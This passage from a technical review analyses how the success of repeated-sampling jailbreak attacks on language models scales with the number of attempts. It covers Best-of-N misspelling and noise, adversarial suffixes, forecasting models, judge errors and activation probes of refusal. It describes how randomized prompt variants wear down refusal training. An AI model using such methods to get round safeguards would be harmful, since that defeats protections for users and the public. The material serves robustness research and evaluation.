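Hughes and colleagues describe the slopes as consistent for many models, but the largest in the table is nearly twice the smallest. Even small differences matter when the curve is extended far beyond the data. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two-point estimate implies a 95% success rate after about 3 million attempts per request, while the constants in the table imply about 700,000.

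### Forecasting from fewer attempts

Hughes and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to results from up to 1,000 attempts and extending the curve. For text, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For images and speech, they predicted the rate after 7,200 attempts, with average errors of 6.3 and 2.5 points. The overall average error was 4.6 points.

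For comparison, the success rates of the six text models in the table rose by about 15 points on average between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. The forecasts were therefore much more accurate than assuming no further growth, but they were still off by a sizeable part of the change.

The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. GPT-4o's curve also bent slightly, because its success rate grew faster than the power law predicted. Hughes and colleagues tried another way of resampling the recorded attempts to reduce the underestimates.

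They also suggest that the attack may eventually work on any request, but the formula already assumes this because its success rate always approaches 100% as N grows. A good fit over 10,000 attempts can't rule out that some requests would never succeed.

### Why a power law is surprising

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a single request should behave very differently. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

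chance of no success in N attempts = (1 − p)^N

The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. For a request with a p = 0.01 chance of success per attempt, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, so ten times as many attempts make failure more than 8,000 times less likely. On the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same increase in attempts only about halves −log(ASR).

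Assuming independence is reasonable for Best-of-N because it ignores earlier results. The probability p is then the average success rate over all the variants the program might generate.

Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted each request separately and found exponential curves in the data from Hughes and colleagues. But they calculated each curve from the request's total numbers of attempts and successes, using a formula that gives a nearly exponential curve whatever order the successes came in. The plots are therefore weaker confirmation of exponential decline than they seem, and the argument for it rests on how the attack works.

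The recorded attempts also weren't fully independent samples. The program ran them in batches of 60 and stopped after a success, so a request that succeeded early contributed much less data. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a minor problem for their explanation, but suspect it made their estimates of b less consistent.

### Averaging over easy and hard requests

The attack success rate is an average over many requests, and an average of exponential curves may not be exponential. For example, three requests might have single-attempt success rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

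| Request | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| p = 0.01 | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| p = 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average (ASR) | 25% | 58% | 88% |

Each request goes from unlikely to succeed to almost certain to succeed over a fairly narrow range of N. The average rises more gradually because that range is different for each request. Most of the gain between 10 and 100 attempts comes from the request with p = 0.01, and most of the gain between 100 and 1,000 comes from the request with p = 0.001.

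With only three requests, the slow growth soon ends. After 10,000 attempts, all three would almost certainly have succeeded, and the average chance that a request had failed every time would be about 0.0015%. For the growth to continue, the set must also contain requests with even lower success rates.

Now suppose there are very many requests and their values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failure is exactly

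∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1 / (N + 1)

It is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. For large N, it is nearly 1/N, a power law with exponent 1.

The exponent depends on which requests remain unanswered. After N attempts, a request whose chance of success per attempt, p, is far above 1/N has almost certainly succeeded, while one with p far below 1/N probably hasn't. So the failure rate is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is 1/N.

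### The general result

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the same reasoning works for other exponents. Let f(p) be the density of requests with single-attempt success rate p, meaning how closely packed they are around that value. If, for p close to zero,

f(p) ≈ Cp^(b−1)

then, for large N,

−log(ASR) ≈ CΓ(b)N^(−b)

where C is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Once b is known, Γ(b) is also just a constant.

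The proof uses the fact that (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. Requests with larger p contribute almost nothing to the failure rate after many attempts, so

average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−Np) Cp^(b−1) dp = CΓ(b)N^(−b)

Substituting u = Np moves the factor N^(−b) outside the integral, leaving the integral that defines Γ(b). When the success rate (ASR) is close to 100%, the failure rate is almost equal to −log(ASR), which gives the fitted formula. For an even spread, b and C are both 1.

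With an exponent of 0.28, about half as many requests would have p between 0.0001 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.01, and the number would roughly halve again with each further tenfold drop in p. With an exponent of 1, each tenfold drop would leave only a tenth as many. A smaller exponent therefore means a larger share of very hard requests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If −log(ASR) follows a power law with exponent b for large N, then the density of p near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1), as long as the density is reasonably smooth there and no requests have p exactly zero. A mixture of easy and hard requests isn't enough to produce a power law. If every request had a success rate of at least 0.01, for example, the average failure rate would eventually fall exponentially.

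For most models, the estimated success rates fitted a distribution of the shape needed to produce a power law. This is a useful check, but not independent evidence, because the estimated rates and the power-law curve both come from the same recorded attempts.

The theorem also applies only when the success rate is close to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached 50% after 10,000 attempts, when −log(ASR) was 0.69, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why the model's results followed a straight line at much lower success rates.

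For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a power law in the failure rate fits about as well as one in −log(ASR). Fitted to the same two points, it gives an exponent of 0.21 instead of 0.28 and predicts a 64% success rate after 1,000 attempts, close to the published 63%. The exponent therefore depends on the formula, and these three points don't show which formula is better.

### What the slope says about misspelling

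The same kind of power law appears in tasks that involve no misspelling or refusal. Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed an earlier study's data on Pythia models repeatedly attempting 128 mathematics problems, and found exponents from 0.19 to 0.37. A power law is therefore not a sign of any particular weakness in safety training.

On all the models, Hughes and colleagues found a steeper slope with misspelled variants than with repeated plain requests. This could mean that misspelling helps most, in relative terms, with the hardest requests. If misspelling instead made every request five times as likely to succeed on each attempt, 100 misspelled attempts would do about as well as 500 plain ones, and the curve would move sideways on the log-log plot without getting steeper.

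But a sideways shift might also explain the result. Plain requests succeeded so rarely in 500 attempts that their curves covered only low success rates, where the slope may still have been changing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to repeat the plain requests until their success rates reached those of the misspelled ones, then compare the slopes.

### Why Llama 3 8B departed from the law

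For Llama 3 8B, −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the 10,000 attempts, so there was no long tail of very hard requests to slow the decline. The three-request example behaves the same way once the attack has probably succeeded on even the hardest request.

This doesn't quite match the results Hughes and colleagues published, in which the Llama 3 curve levelled off because human reviewers overturned some of the judge's flags. Schaeffer and colleagues may have used the flags from before this review, which would explain why they counted every request as broken. The papers may also refer to slightly different versions of the model.

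If the difference is due to the review, neither curve is fully reliable at large N. Counting the overturned flags as successes overstates the attack's success rate, while counting those requests as failures may understate it.

### Predicting success from 100 attempts

The link between difficulty and the power law suggests another way to forecast an attack. Instead of extending the average curve, researchers can estimate how p varies between requests and calculate the curve from that. Feng and colleagues did this using the Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

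p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

Near p = 0, the factor (1 − p)^(β−1) is close to 1, so the density has the form that the theorem requires, with α as the exponent. For large N, this gives

ASR ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α)

A larger α makes the failure rate fall faster. This is clear from the formula, although one passage in the paper describes the opposite effect.

To estimate α and β, Feng and colleagues counted how often each request succeeded in n attempts and found the values that made those counts most likely. Their best method then started from the success rate observed after n attempts:

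predicted ASR after N attempts = 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

In the attack on GPT-4.1 mini, about 77% of the requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, according to HarmBench's classifier. With the reported α of 0.37, ten times as many attempts should shrink the 23% that never succeeded to about 10%, giving a success rate of about 90%. The average prediction over five runs was 89.4%, and the measured rate was 92.6%.

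A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its p, predicted only 77.2% because it sets p to zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts. A request with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The Beta distribution allows for such requests even though their rates are too low to measure.

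Feng and colleagues tested their method on three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The misspelling attack was harder to predict, with an average error of about 2.8 points. In some of the other tests, nearly every request had already succeeded within 100 attempts, so there was little left to predict.

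The Beta distribution passed statistical tests of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations, including three of the four with misspelling; the fourth was borderline. Passing means only that the results were compatible with a Beta distribution, and Biroli argues for a different one, under which the exponent changes slowly with N.

The exponent also depends on the judge. For misspelled requests to Llama 3.1 8B, α was 0.81 with HarmBench's classifier and 0.54 with a judge based on GPT-4.1 mini. Ten times as many attempts would therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of 6.5 with the first judge and 3.5 with the second.

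### Problems with small samples

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already used a Beta distribution in a similar way in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They explain that fitting a straight line to average success rates can give poor forecasts because ordinary linear regression assumes that errors are independent and have equal variance. The rates at different values of N come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some rates are much more uncertain than others.

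The trend in early results can also differ from the later trend. Suppose the failure rate after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.25. After 10 attempts, the first term is 0.09 and the second is about 0.06. After 10,000 attempts, they are 0.00009 and 0.01. A line fitted to the early results would be too steep and would predict far too few failures at large N.

In tests on mathematics, programming and jailbreaking, the Beta method gave the most accurate forecasts overall. The regression often did badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. As described in the paper, the regression fits a line to −log(ASR). Hughes and colleagues instead fitted a line to the logarithm of −log(ASR), so their formula can never exceed 100%.

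Kazdan and colleagues also found a flaw in Schaeffer and colleagues' method for estimating the distribution of p. The method grouped observed success rates into bins, which made very hard requests seem more common than they were and made forecasts too low for large N. The mathematical link between the distribution and the power law doesn't depend on this method.

No method can tell a very hard request from an impossible one without enough attempts. A request with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has only a 1% chance of succeeding in 10,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues describe an extended version of their model in which some share of requests, π, can never succeed:

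ASR ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α))

If 5% of requests were impossible (π = 0.05), the success rate would level off at 95%. The main forecasts assume that π is zero, so impossible requests would make them too high. The forecasts were more often too low than too high, so impossible requests don't seem to have been the main source of error up to 1,000 attempts.

### What the curve doesn't explain

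The theory derives the curve from differences in difficulty, but doesn't explain those differences. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report results that follow a power law. Neither suggestion explains why a model resists one request more than another, or why the same requests tend to be hard for different models.

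The exponent also depends partly on the test set. Even with the same model, adding many requests that are almost impossible to break would lower the exponent, and removing the hardest ones would eventually make the curve exponential. Feng and colleagues caution that their fitted values may change with a different set of requests.

The curve also doesn't show how success varies between variants of one request. Suppose every variant of one request has a 1% chance of success, while for another request, 1 in 100 variants always succeeds and the rest always fail. Both requests have p = 0.01, so when every attempt uses a new variant, they have the same chance of success after N attempts. But the model would be equally close to answering every variant of the first request, while a few spellings of the second would reliably prevent refusal.

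## Whether the power law is exact and what sets each request's resistance

If the power law were exact, researchers could extend a measured curve to any number of attempts. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that under strong attacks the failure rate stops following a power law and begins to fall exponentially. Biroli argues that the power law's exponent keeps changing even before then, and that a test set with too few requests can by itself produce the exponential decline.

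### From a power law to an exponential

Halder and colleagues drew many replies to the same prompt, without typos. They compared plain harmful requests with requests to which they had added adversarial text, produced by two automated methods called GCG and AutoDAN. After N replies, the failure rate behaved roughly like this:

plain request: failure rate ≈ C N^(−ν)

with added text: failure rate ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)

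Here C is a constant, ν is the exponent of the power law, and μ sets the strength of the exponential factor. If μ is 0.001, that factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. Its effect is therefore hard to see until N approaches 1/μ, after which it dominates.

Which formula applies depends on the success rates of the safest requests. If some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues, the same condition Schaeffer and colleagues derived. But if even the safest request gets a harmful reply 0.1% of the time, its chance of failing on all N attempts is 0.999^N, and μ is about 0.001. On this account, a strong attack changes the shape of the curve because it gives every request at least some minimum success rate.

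The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports similar trends in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, which the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed nearly straight. A straight line over a limited range could also mean that μ was too small to notice.

To explain the change, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model based on spin glasses, materials whose magnetic atoms pull on one another in conflicting ways and can settle into many arrangements. A reply is a string of tokens that each take one of two values. The prompt assigns random weights to groups of tokens. These weights determine the energy of every possible reply, and replies with low energy are more likely. The likely replies form clusters, some of which the researchers label unsafe.

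In this model, adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that pulls replies towards the unsafe clusters. A weak field, which corresponds to a short piece of added text, leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe and produces a power law, while a strong field gives every prompt some chance of an unsafe reply and produces the exponential. So one mechanism can generate both curves, but the model is very different from a real language model and has no counterpart to recovering a word or recognising harm.

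### When one request decides the curve

On any finite test set, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially with the number of attempts, unless some requests can never succeed. Suppose the hardest request has a success rate of 0.001 per attempt and the next hardest has 0.002. After 5,000 attempts, the hardest has a 0.7% chance of never having succeeded, and the next hardest has a 0.005% chance. Nearly all the remaining failure comes from the hardest request, so the average failure rate follows that request's exponential curve.

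Biroli found this pattern by testing 10,000 noisy variants of each of 400 requests on Qwen2.5 3B. The hardest request succeeded about once in 111 attempts, as judged by Granite Guardian. The failure curve followed Biroli's prediction up to roughly that many attempts and then diverged from it. Once a single request with success rate p accounts for most of the remaining failures, the local exponent (the slope of the log-log plot at a given N) is about Np. At 10,000 attempts, Np is about 90, close to the roughly 100 that Biroli measured.

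Biroli also drew random subsets of the requests. Smaller subsets departed from the power law after fewer attempts, because their hardest request was usually easier. If every request had shared some minimum success rate, the departure would have tended to occur after the same number of attempts regardless of subset size.

This is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't show that Halder and colleagues' crossover has the same cause. A stronger attack raises the success rate of the hardest request in the test set, so it would also make the finite-set crossover happen earlier. Repeating their experiment with increasingly large sets of requests would help separate the explanations.

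A judge's false alarms can also produce an exponential stage. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies to every request, every request appears to have a success rate of at least 1%. In Biroli's run, a human reviewer labelled 97 replies that only Granite had flagged, all to the 20 hardest requests, and found two harmful. The exponential stage in the Granite results therefore mostly reflects the judge's mistakes. With HarmBench's stricter classifier, the crossover didn't appear within 10,000 attempts, and Biroli's fit places it at around 20,000.

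Halder and colleagues used Mistral 7B as a judge, so false alarms could have affected their curves too. To explain the crossover, false alarms would have to be more common for requests with added text, because the plain requests did not show it.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open a similar question about repeating plain requests: whether the extra successes are harmful answers that training had made unlikely, or incoherent replies that got past the judge. In an informal manual review, they estimated that the model had really answered 42% of the requests, close to the 50% from their stricter judge. Most of the successes counted by the stricter judge therefore seem to be real, while many of those counted by the keyword search were not.

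### Separating the request from the variant

A request's average success rate combines two kinds of randomness. Some variants may work better than others, and the same variant may get different replies. Best-of-N usually takes one reply per variant, so its results can't separate the two kinds.

The last section ended with two requests, one where every variant has a 1% chance of success and one where a single variant in 100 works reliably. If a researcher samples 100 replies to one random variant of each, the first request succeeds at least once 63% of the time and the second only 1% of the time. With one reply to each of 100 random variants, both succeed at least once 63% of the time.

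Biroli therefore collected 300 replies to each of 100 variants of every request in the main runs, which gives a separate estimate of each variant's success rate.

### The trap model

Physicists use trap models to describe particles stuck in valleys of different depths. Random thermal motion occasionally carries a particle out, and the deeper the valley, the longer this takes. Biroli treats refusal as a valley and gives the probability that one reply to one variant is harmful as

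p = min(1, e^(−α−η/T))

Each request has its own α, which is the same for all its variants. A further non-negative barrier, η, is drawn anew for each variant, and T is the temperature used to sample replies. The minimum only prevents p from exceeding 1.

Suppose α is 2 and the temperature is 1. A variant with η = 0 has a 13.5% chance of success, one with η = 1 has a 5.0% chance, and one with η = 3 has a 0.7% chance. No variant of this request can have a higher chance than 13.5%.

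Biroli assumes that η follows an exponential distribution, in which small barriers are the most common and the average is 1/β. Each request has its own β. When α isn't negative, averaging over all the variants of a request gives

average p = e^(−α) × βT / (1 + βT)

With α = 2, β = 0.5 and T = 1, the average is 13.5% × 1/3, or 4.5%. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a single barrier for the whole request:

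E = −log(average p) = α + log(1 + 1/(βT))

Here E is 3.1. When every attempt uses a new variant, E alone determines how quickly the request succeeds. The separate values of α and β matter only when the same variant gets more than one reply.

The model accounts for one of the patterns in the resending experiment. For a typical request to Qwen2.5 7B, Biroli's fitted values of α = 2.14 and β = 0.12 imply that a new variant succeeds 1.3% of the time, while a variant that has already succeeded once works 6.2% of the time when sent again. The second rate is higher because variants that succeed once tend to have low barriers.

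To describe a whole test set, Biroli assumes that α and log β each follow a bell curve. This takes five numbers: the average and spread of each, and the correlation between them.

### Why the exponent keeps rising

Under these assumptions, the request barriers E also roughly follow a bell curve. After N attempts, most requests with E well below log N have succeeded, and most with E well above it haven't. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with E above log N.

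The table shows this share for a test set with an average barrier of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Attempts | log N | Share of requests with E above log N | Reduction from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 80% | |
| 100 | 4.6 | 38% | 2.1 times |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.3% | 5.2 times |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.46% | 16 times |

Under an exact power law, every tenfold increase in attempts would reduce the failure rate by the same factor. Here the factor keeps growing, because a bell curve falls away faster and faster in its tail. For very large N, the local exponent is approximately

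(log N − average E) / (standard deviation of E)²

It grows with the logarithm of N, so it can look constant over a short range. A wide spread of barriers slows the change further.

On Qwen2.5 3B, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at N = 2 attempts to above 2 at N between 100 and 1,000. This rise is weaker evidence against a power law than it appears, because the hardest request had begun to affect the results by about 111 attempts, which is within the 100 to 1,000 range.

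The original formula would also produce some of the rise in the exponent at small N. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to −log(ASR), while Biroli measures the exponent of the failure rate, and the two exponents agree only when success is close to 100%. With the two-point estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original formula gives a failure-rate exponent of 0.17 after 100 attempts and 0.25 after 10,000. Under that formula the exponent can never exceed 0.28, whereas Biroli's has no upper limit. The Beta model used by Feng and colleagues also gives an exponent that rises and then levels off.

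The results for Qwen2.5 7B are a better test. No single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failure until after 5,000 attempts, so the hardest request can't explain the rise.

| Local exponent after N attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured with Granite Guardian | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured with HarmBench's classifier | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
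| Trap model fitted to HarmBench labels | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Fitting a power law in −log(ASR) to the first 100 attempts gave exponents between 0.13 and 0.28. The measured values rose well beyond that with either judge and showed no sign of levelling off.

The original Best-of-N results contain hints of the same drift. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for models with high final success rates, and GPT-4o's success rate grew faster than its power law predicted. A rising exponent would cause both, although their resampling method could also have contributed.

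### Testing the forecasts

Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: the chat versions of Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and a base version of Qwen2.5 7B without safety training. The two Qwen chat models received 400 AdvBench requests and the others received 100. Replies stopped after 96 tokens, which limited how much harmful detail they could contain.

For the two Qwen chat models, Biroli fitted the trap model to the runs with 100 variants and predicted the failure rate in a separate run with up to 10,000. The table gives the average error in the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate. An error of 0.09 means the prediction was off by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.30 means a factor of 2.

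| Model and judge | Trap model | Beta model | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, Granite Guardian | 0.09 | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, both judges agree | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Granite Guardian | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both judges agree | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The trap model did best in every case, but 100 variants with 300 replies each make 30,000 replies per request, three times as many as in the run it predicted. The result is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for a way to forecast with fewer replies. Feng and colleagues designed the Beta method for shorter forecasts, and on Qwen2.5 3B with Granite's labels, it was as accurate as the trap model up to about 300 attempts.

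The trap model also predicted results for requests it wasn't fitted to. Biroli split the 400 requests in half at random 20 times, fitted the model to one half and predicted the other. With HarmBench's labels, the average error was 0.04 on the 3B model and 0.07 on the 7B model, compared with 0.15 and 0.21 for the Beta model. With Granite's labels on the 3B model, both methods did poorly (0.46 and 0.59), because one or two requests determined the end of each curve.

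A test on 200 HarmBench requests was less decisive. With Granite's labels, the trap model's error was 0.11, against 0.19 for the Beta model and 0.78 for a power law. With the stricter labels, 86 or 135 of the requests never succeeded in 1,950 attempts, depending on which labels were used. All three methods were then accurate to within 0.04 because the failure rate had barely fallen.

These tests can't establish that the barriers follow a bell curve in the far tail. Only about one request in 740 should lie more than three standard deviations above the average, so a set of 400 will often contain none. Predictions for much larger N depend on those rare requests.

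### What the fitted barriers depend on

The fitted values give some idea of where a request's resistance comes from. In the table, a small β means that variants usually have high additional barriers.

| Model | Average α | Typical β | Average E | Spread of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.56 | 7.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 2.14 | 0.12 | 4.40 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, chat | 1.81 | 0.41 | 3.07 | 0.55 |
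| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.47 | 0.14 | 2.75 | 1.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 2.68 | 2.5 | 3.03 | 0.69 |

The two versions of Qwen2.5 7B give the fairest comparison because they received equally strong noise. The training that turned the base model into a chat model raised the average barrier from 0.72 to 4.40, which lowers a typical request's success rate per attempt from 49% to about 1%. It also made requests differ much more in their resistance. Most of the resistance, and most of the variation that produces the slow curve, therefore appeared during this training.

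Biroli suggests that Gemma resists mainly through α and Llama mainly through η. This difference may not hold in other settings, because α depends on the noise and the judge. On Qwen2.5 3B, doubling the noise lowered the average α from 5.00 to 1.66. Switching from Granite to HarmBench's classifier raised it from 1.81 to 4.70 on the same replies. α therefore describes a request under a particular kind and strength of noise, as scored by a particular judge, and is not a fixed property of the request.

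For a given setup, though, estimates of E are stable. Biroli estimated it once from the runs with many replies per variant and again from the separate 10,000-variant runs. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.85 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.96 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Subject matter may explain some of the differences between requests. With Granite's labels, the average barriers for six categories of harm in the HarmBench requests ranged from 2.6 to 3.8. The spread was 0.77 over all requests and 0.66 within categories, so category accounted for about a quarter of the variance. With the stricter labels, the differences between categories were not statistically significant, so they may have appeared only because Granite raises more false alarms on some subjects than on others.

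### Changing the temperature

When a model chooses between two tokens, the temperature T divides the whole gap between their scores. If refusal worked the same way, T would divide both α and η, but in Biroli's formula it divides only η. For a variant with α = 2 and η = 2, the two rules give the same success rate at temperature 1 but different rates at other temperatures.

| Temperature | T divides only η | T divides α and η |
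|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 3.6% | 6.9% |

Biroli reran 100 requests on Qwen2.5 3B at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, with the same noise as before. The trap model's predictions from the results at temperature 1 had errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than predictions that divided both numbers by the temperature T. The fitted average of α stayed about the same.

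So part of a request's resistance doesn't seem to depend on temperature, at least between 0.5 and 1.5. Biroli interprets this part as a narrow passage between refusing and answering, and η as a height the model has to climb. The experiment supports the formula but doesn't test this physical picture, and it covers only one small model.

The formula also fails at temperature 0. As T approaches zero, η/T grows without limit, so the predicted success rate of every variant with a positive η falls to zero. But Best-of-N on text kept most of its success at temperature 0 on most models, apparently because some misspelled variants make a harmful answer the most likely response. The trap model has no such variants when α is positive, because it limits every variant's success rate to at most e^(−α).

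### Reading a variant's barrier before the reply

If η is a property of the variant, the model's activations should reflect it before the reply begins. Biroli's probe supports this. It explained 69% of the variation in success between variants of the same request (R² = 0.69). The probe compared each variant only with others of the same request, so it couldn't score well just by detecting difficult requests.

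Repeating the test at every layer showed where the information appears at the prompt's last token. In Qwen2.5 3B, R² was 0.24 at layer 4, 0.41 at layer 20 and 0.67 at layer 31 of 36. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 0.76 at layer 29 of 32. In all five models, R² peaked between 80% and 95% of the way through the layers. The lowest peak was 0.19, in Gemma. With only 32 replies per variant, Gemma's measured success rates were so noisy that even a perfect probe would have reached an R² of only about 0.44.

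At the embedding layer, before any attention, R² was zero in every model. Biroli concludes that the probe isn't reading the words themselves, but the zero may be trivial. The noise affected only the tokens of the user's request, and a chat prompt normally ends with template tokens that are the same in every variant. Biroli doesn't say which token the probe read. If it was a template token, its embedding was identical in all variants, so no probe could have distinguished them.

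The late peak is also hard to interpret because it shows when information about success is clearest at the last position, and the model may compute that information earlier at other positions. *Before the Last Token* (2026) gives an example from harmful requests wrapped in longer jailbreak prompts. It examined prompts that a probe for harm had missed at the final token and, for Llama 3.1 8B, located the original request inside 87 of them. In those prompts, the probe's average score was 0.998 at the request's tokens and 0.174 at the final token.

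The method partly produces that contrast, because the researchers selected prompts with low final scores and took the highest score anywhere in the request. Still, when requests were sent directly, the final score stayed above 0.92. A probe at the last token can therefore miss harm that the model represents clearly at earlier positions.

Biroli also tested whether the probe's direction affects refusal. For 30 requests to Qwen2.5 3B, adding the direction to the prompt's vectors at layer 30 raised the rate of flagged replies from 6.1% to 15.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 2.5%. A random direction of the same size left the rate between 5.5% and 7.1%. But these changes to the vectors were much larger than the differences between ordinary variants. A change of ordinary size had only about a thirtieth of the effect expected from the correlation.

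Changing the noise itself worked much better. Biroli shifted it slightly to raise or lower the barrier that the probe predicted. Raising the prediction by about one standard deviation cut the success rate from 5.6% to 2.2%, and lowering it by about the same amount increased the success rate to 16.4%. Equally large random shifts had almost no effect. The probe therefore tracks something that the noise changes and that affects refusal, but most of the effect must pass through other parts of the model's activations.

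These figures exclude a few cases in which the shift produced abnormally large vectors. Granite flagged most of the replies in those cases, while HarmBench's classifier flagged almost none. If those cases are included, the decrease to 2.2% disappears. HarmBench's labels showed the same overall pattern for the shifted noise, but the effect was about half as large.

### From embedding noise to misspelling

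Most of Biroli's experiments added noise to the embeddings, so they can't show how a model handles words broken into unfamiliar fragments. An appendix reports one experiment with scrambled letters, random capitals and altered characters, at lower rates than in the original Best-of-N attack. The experiment tested Qwen2.5 3B on 100 requests, with 100 variants of each and 200 replies per variant.

The trap model fitted these results well. The values of α and log β were compatible with bell curves, and the predicted success rates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. But Biroli had no 10,000-variant run with misspelling, so the exponent's drift at large N has not been tested for typos. The fitted barriers averaged 4.27, with a spread of 1.25. With these values, Biroli's formula gives an exponent of about 0.7 after 100 attempts and 1.6 after 1,000, which a longer run could check.

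The labels are also a weakness, because human review upheld only 14% of Granite's flags. The main fits therefore describe what Granite flags more than what people would call a successful jailbreak. Repeating the analysis with stricter labels produced a curve of the same shape, which lessens this concern.

Stricter judges can also miss harmful replies. In the 10,000-variant run on Qwen2.5 3B, about 3.8 million of the 4 million replies were flagged by neither judge. The reviewer labelled 96 of these and found three harmful. If that rate held for all the unflagged replies, about 120,000 of them would be harmful, roughly four times as many as the judges caught together. Three replies are too few for a firm estimate, but even at a rate of 1%, the judges would have missed more harmful replies than they found.

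### Connecting the barriers to words and refusal

The barriers describe how often a variant succeeds without explaining why. To succeed, a variant has to keep enough of its meaning and also avoid refusal. Writing u for the chance that the model understands it, and r for the chance that the model answers if it does,

p = u × r

−log p = −log u − log r

Suppose a model understands 30 of 100 variants and answers two of those. The barrier is 1.2 + 2.7 = 3.9, with the first part due to misreading and the second to refusal. A request that the model always understands but answers 2% of the time has the same total barrier. Neither E nor the separate values of α and η can distinguish these cases.

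In Biroli's experiments on Qwen2.5 3B, doubling the noise from its lowest setting raised the median success rate from 0.1% to 4.5%. Stronger noise did not raise it further, and replies began to lose coherence. These results fit the idea that noise has two opposing effects, so the most successful variants may be those damaged enough to weaken refusal but not enough to hide the request.

The experiment proposed in the section on refusal measures word recovery, harmfulness and refusal in many variants of one request. It could also connect η to these steps. If success varied with refusal while word recovery stayed high, η would mainly reflect a failure to refuse. Success might rise and then fall as word recovery increases, so a probe that detects only linear relations could miss the pattern.

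Testing what sets α would mean comparing different requests. If α measures how firmly training taught the model to refuse a request, requests with a high α should produce a stronger refusal signal when spelled normally. Some requests might instead have a high α because they are difficult to answer in a way the judge counts as harmful, and human review of the replies could help identify these.

Researchers could also re-estimate the barriers after repairing the vectors of the misspelled words. Any large differences that remained between variants would have to come from elsewhere in the prompt. Strengthening the refusal direction by the same amount in every variant would show whether refusal contributes mainly to α, to η or to both.
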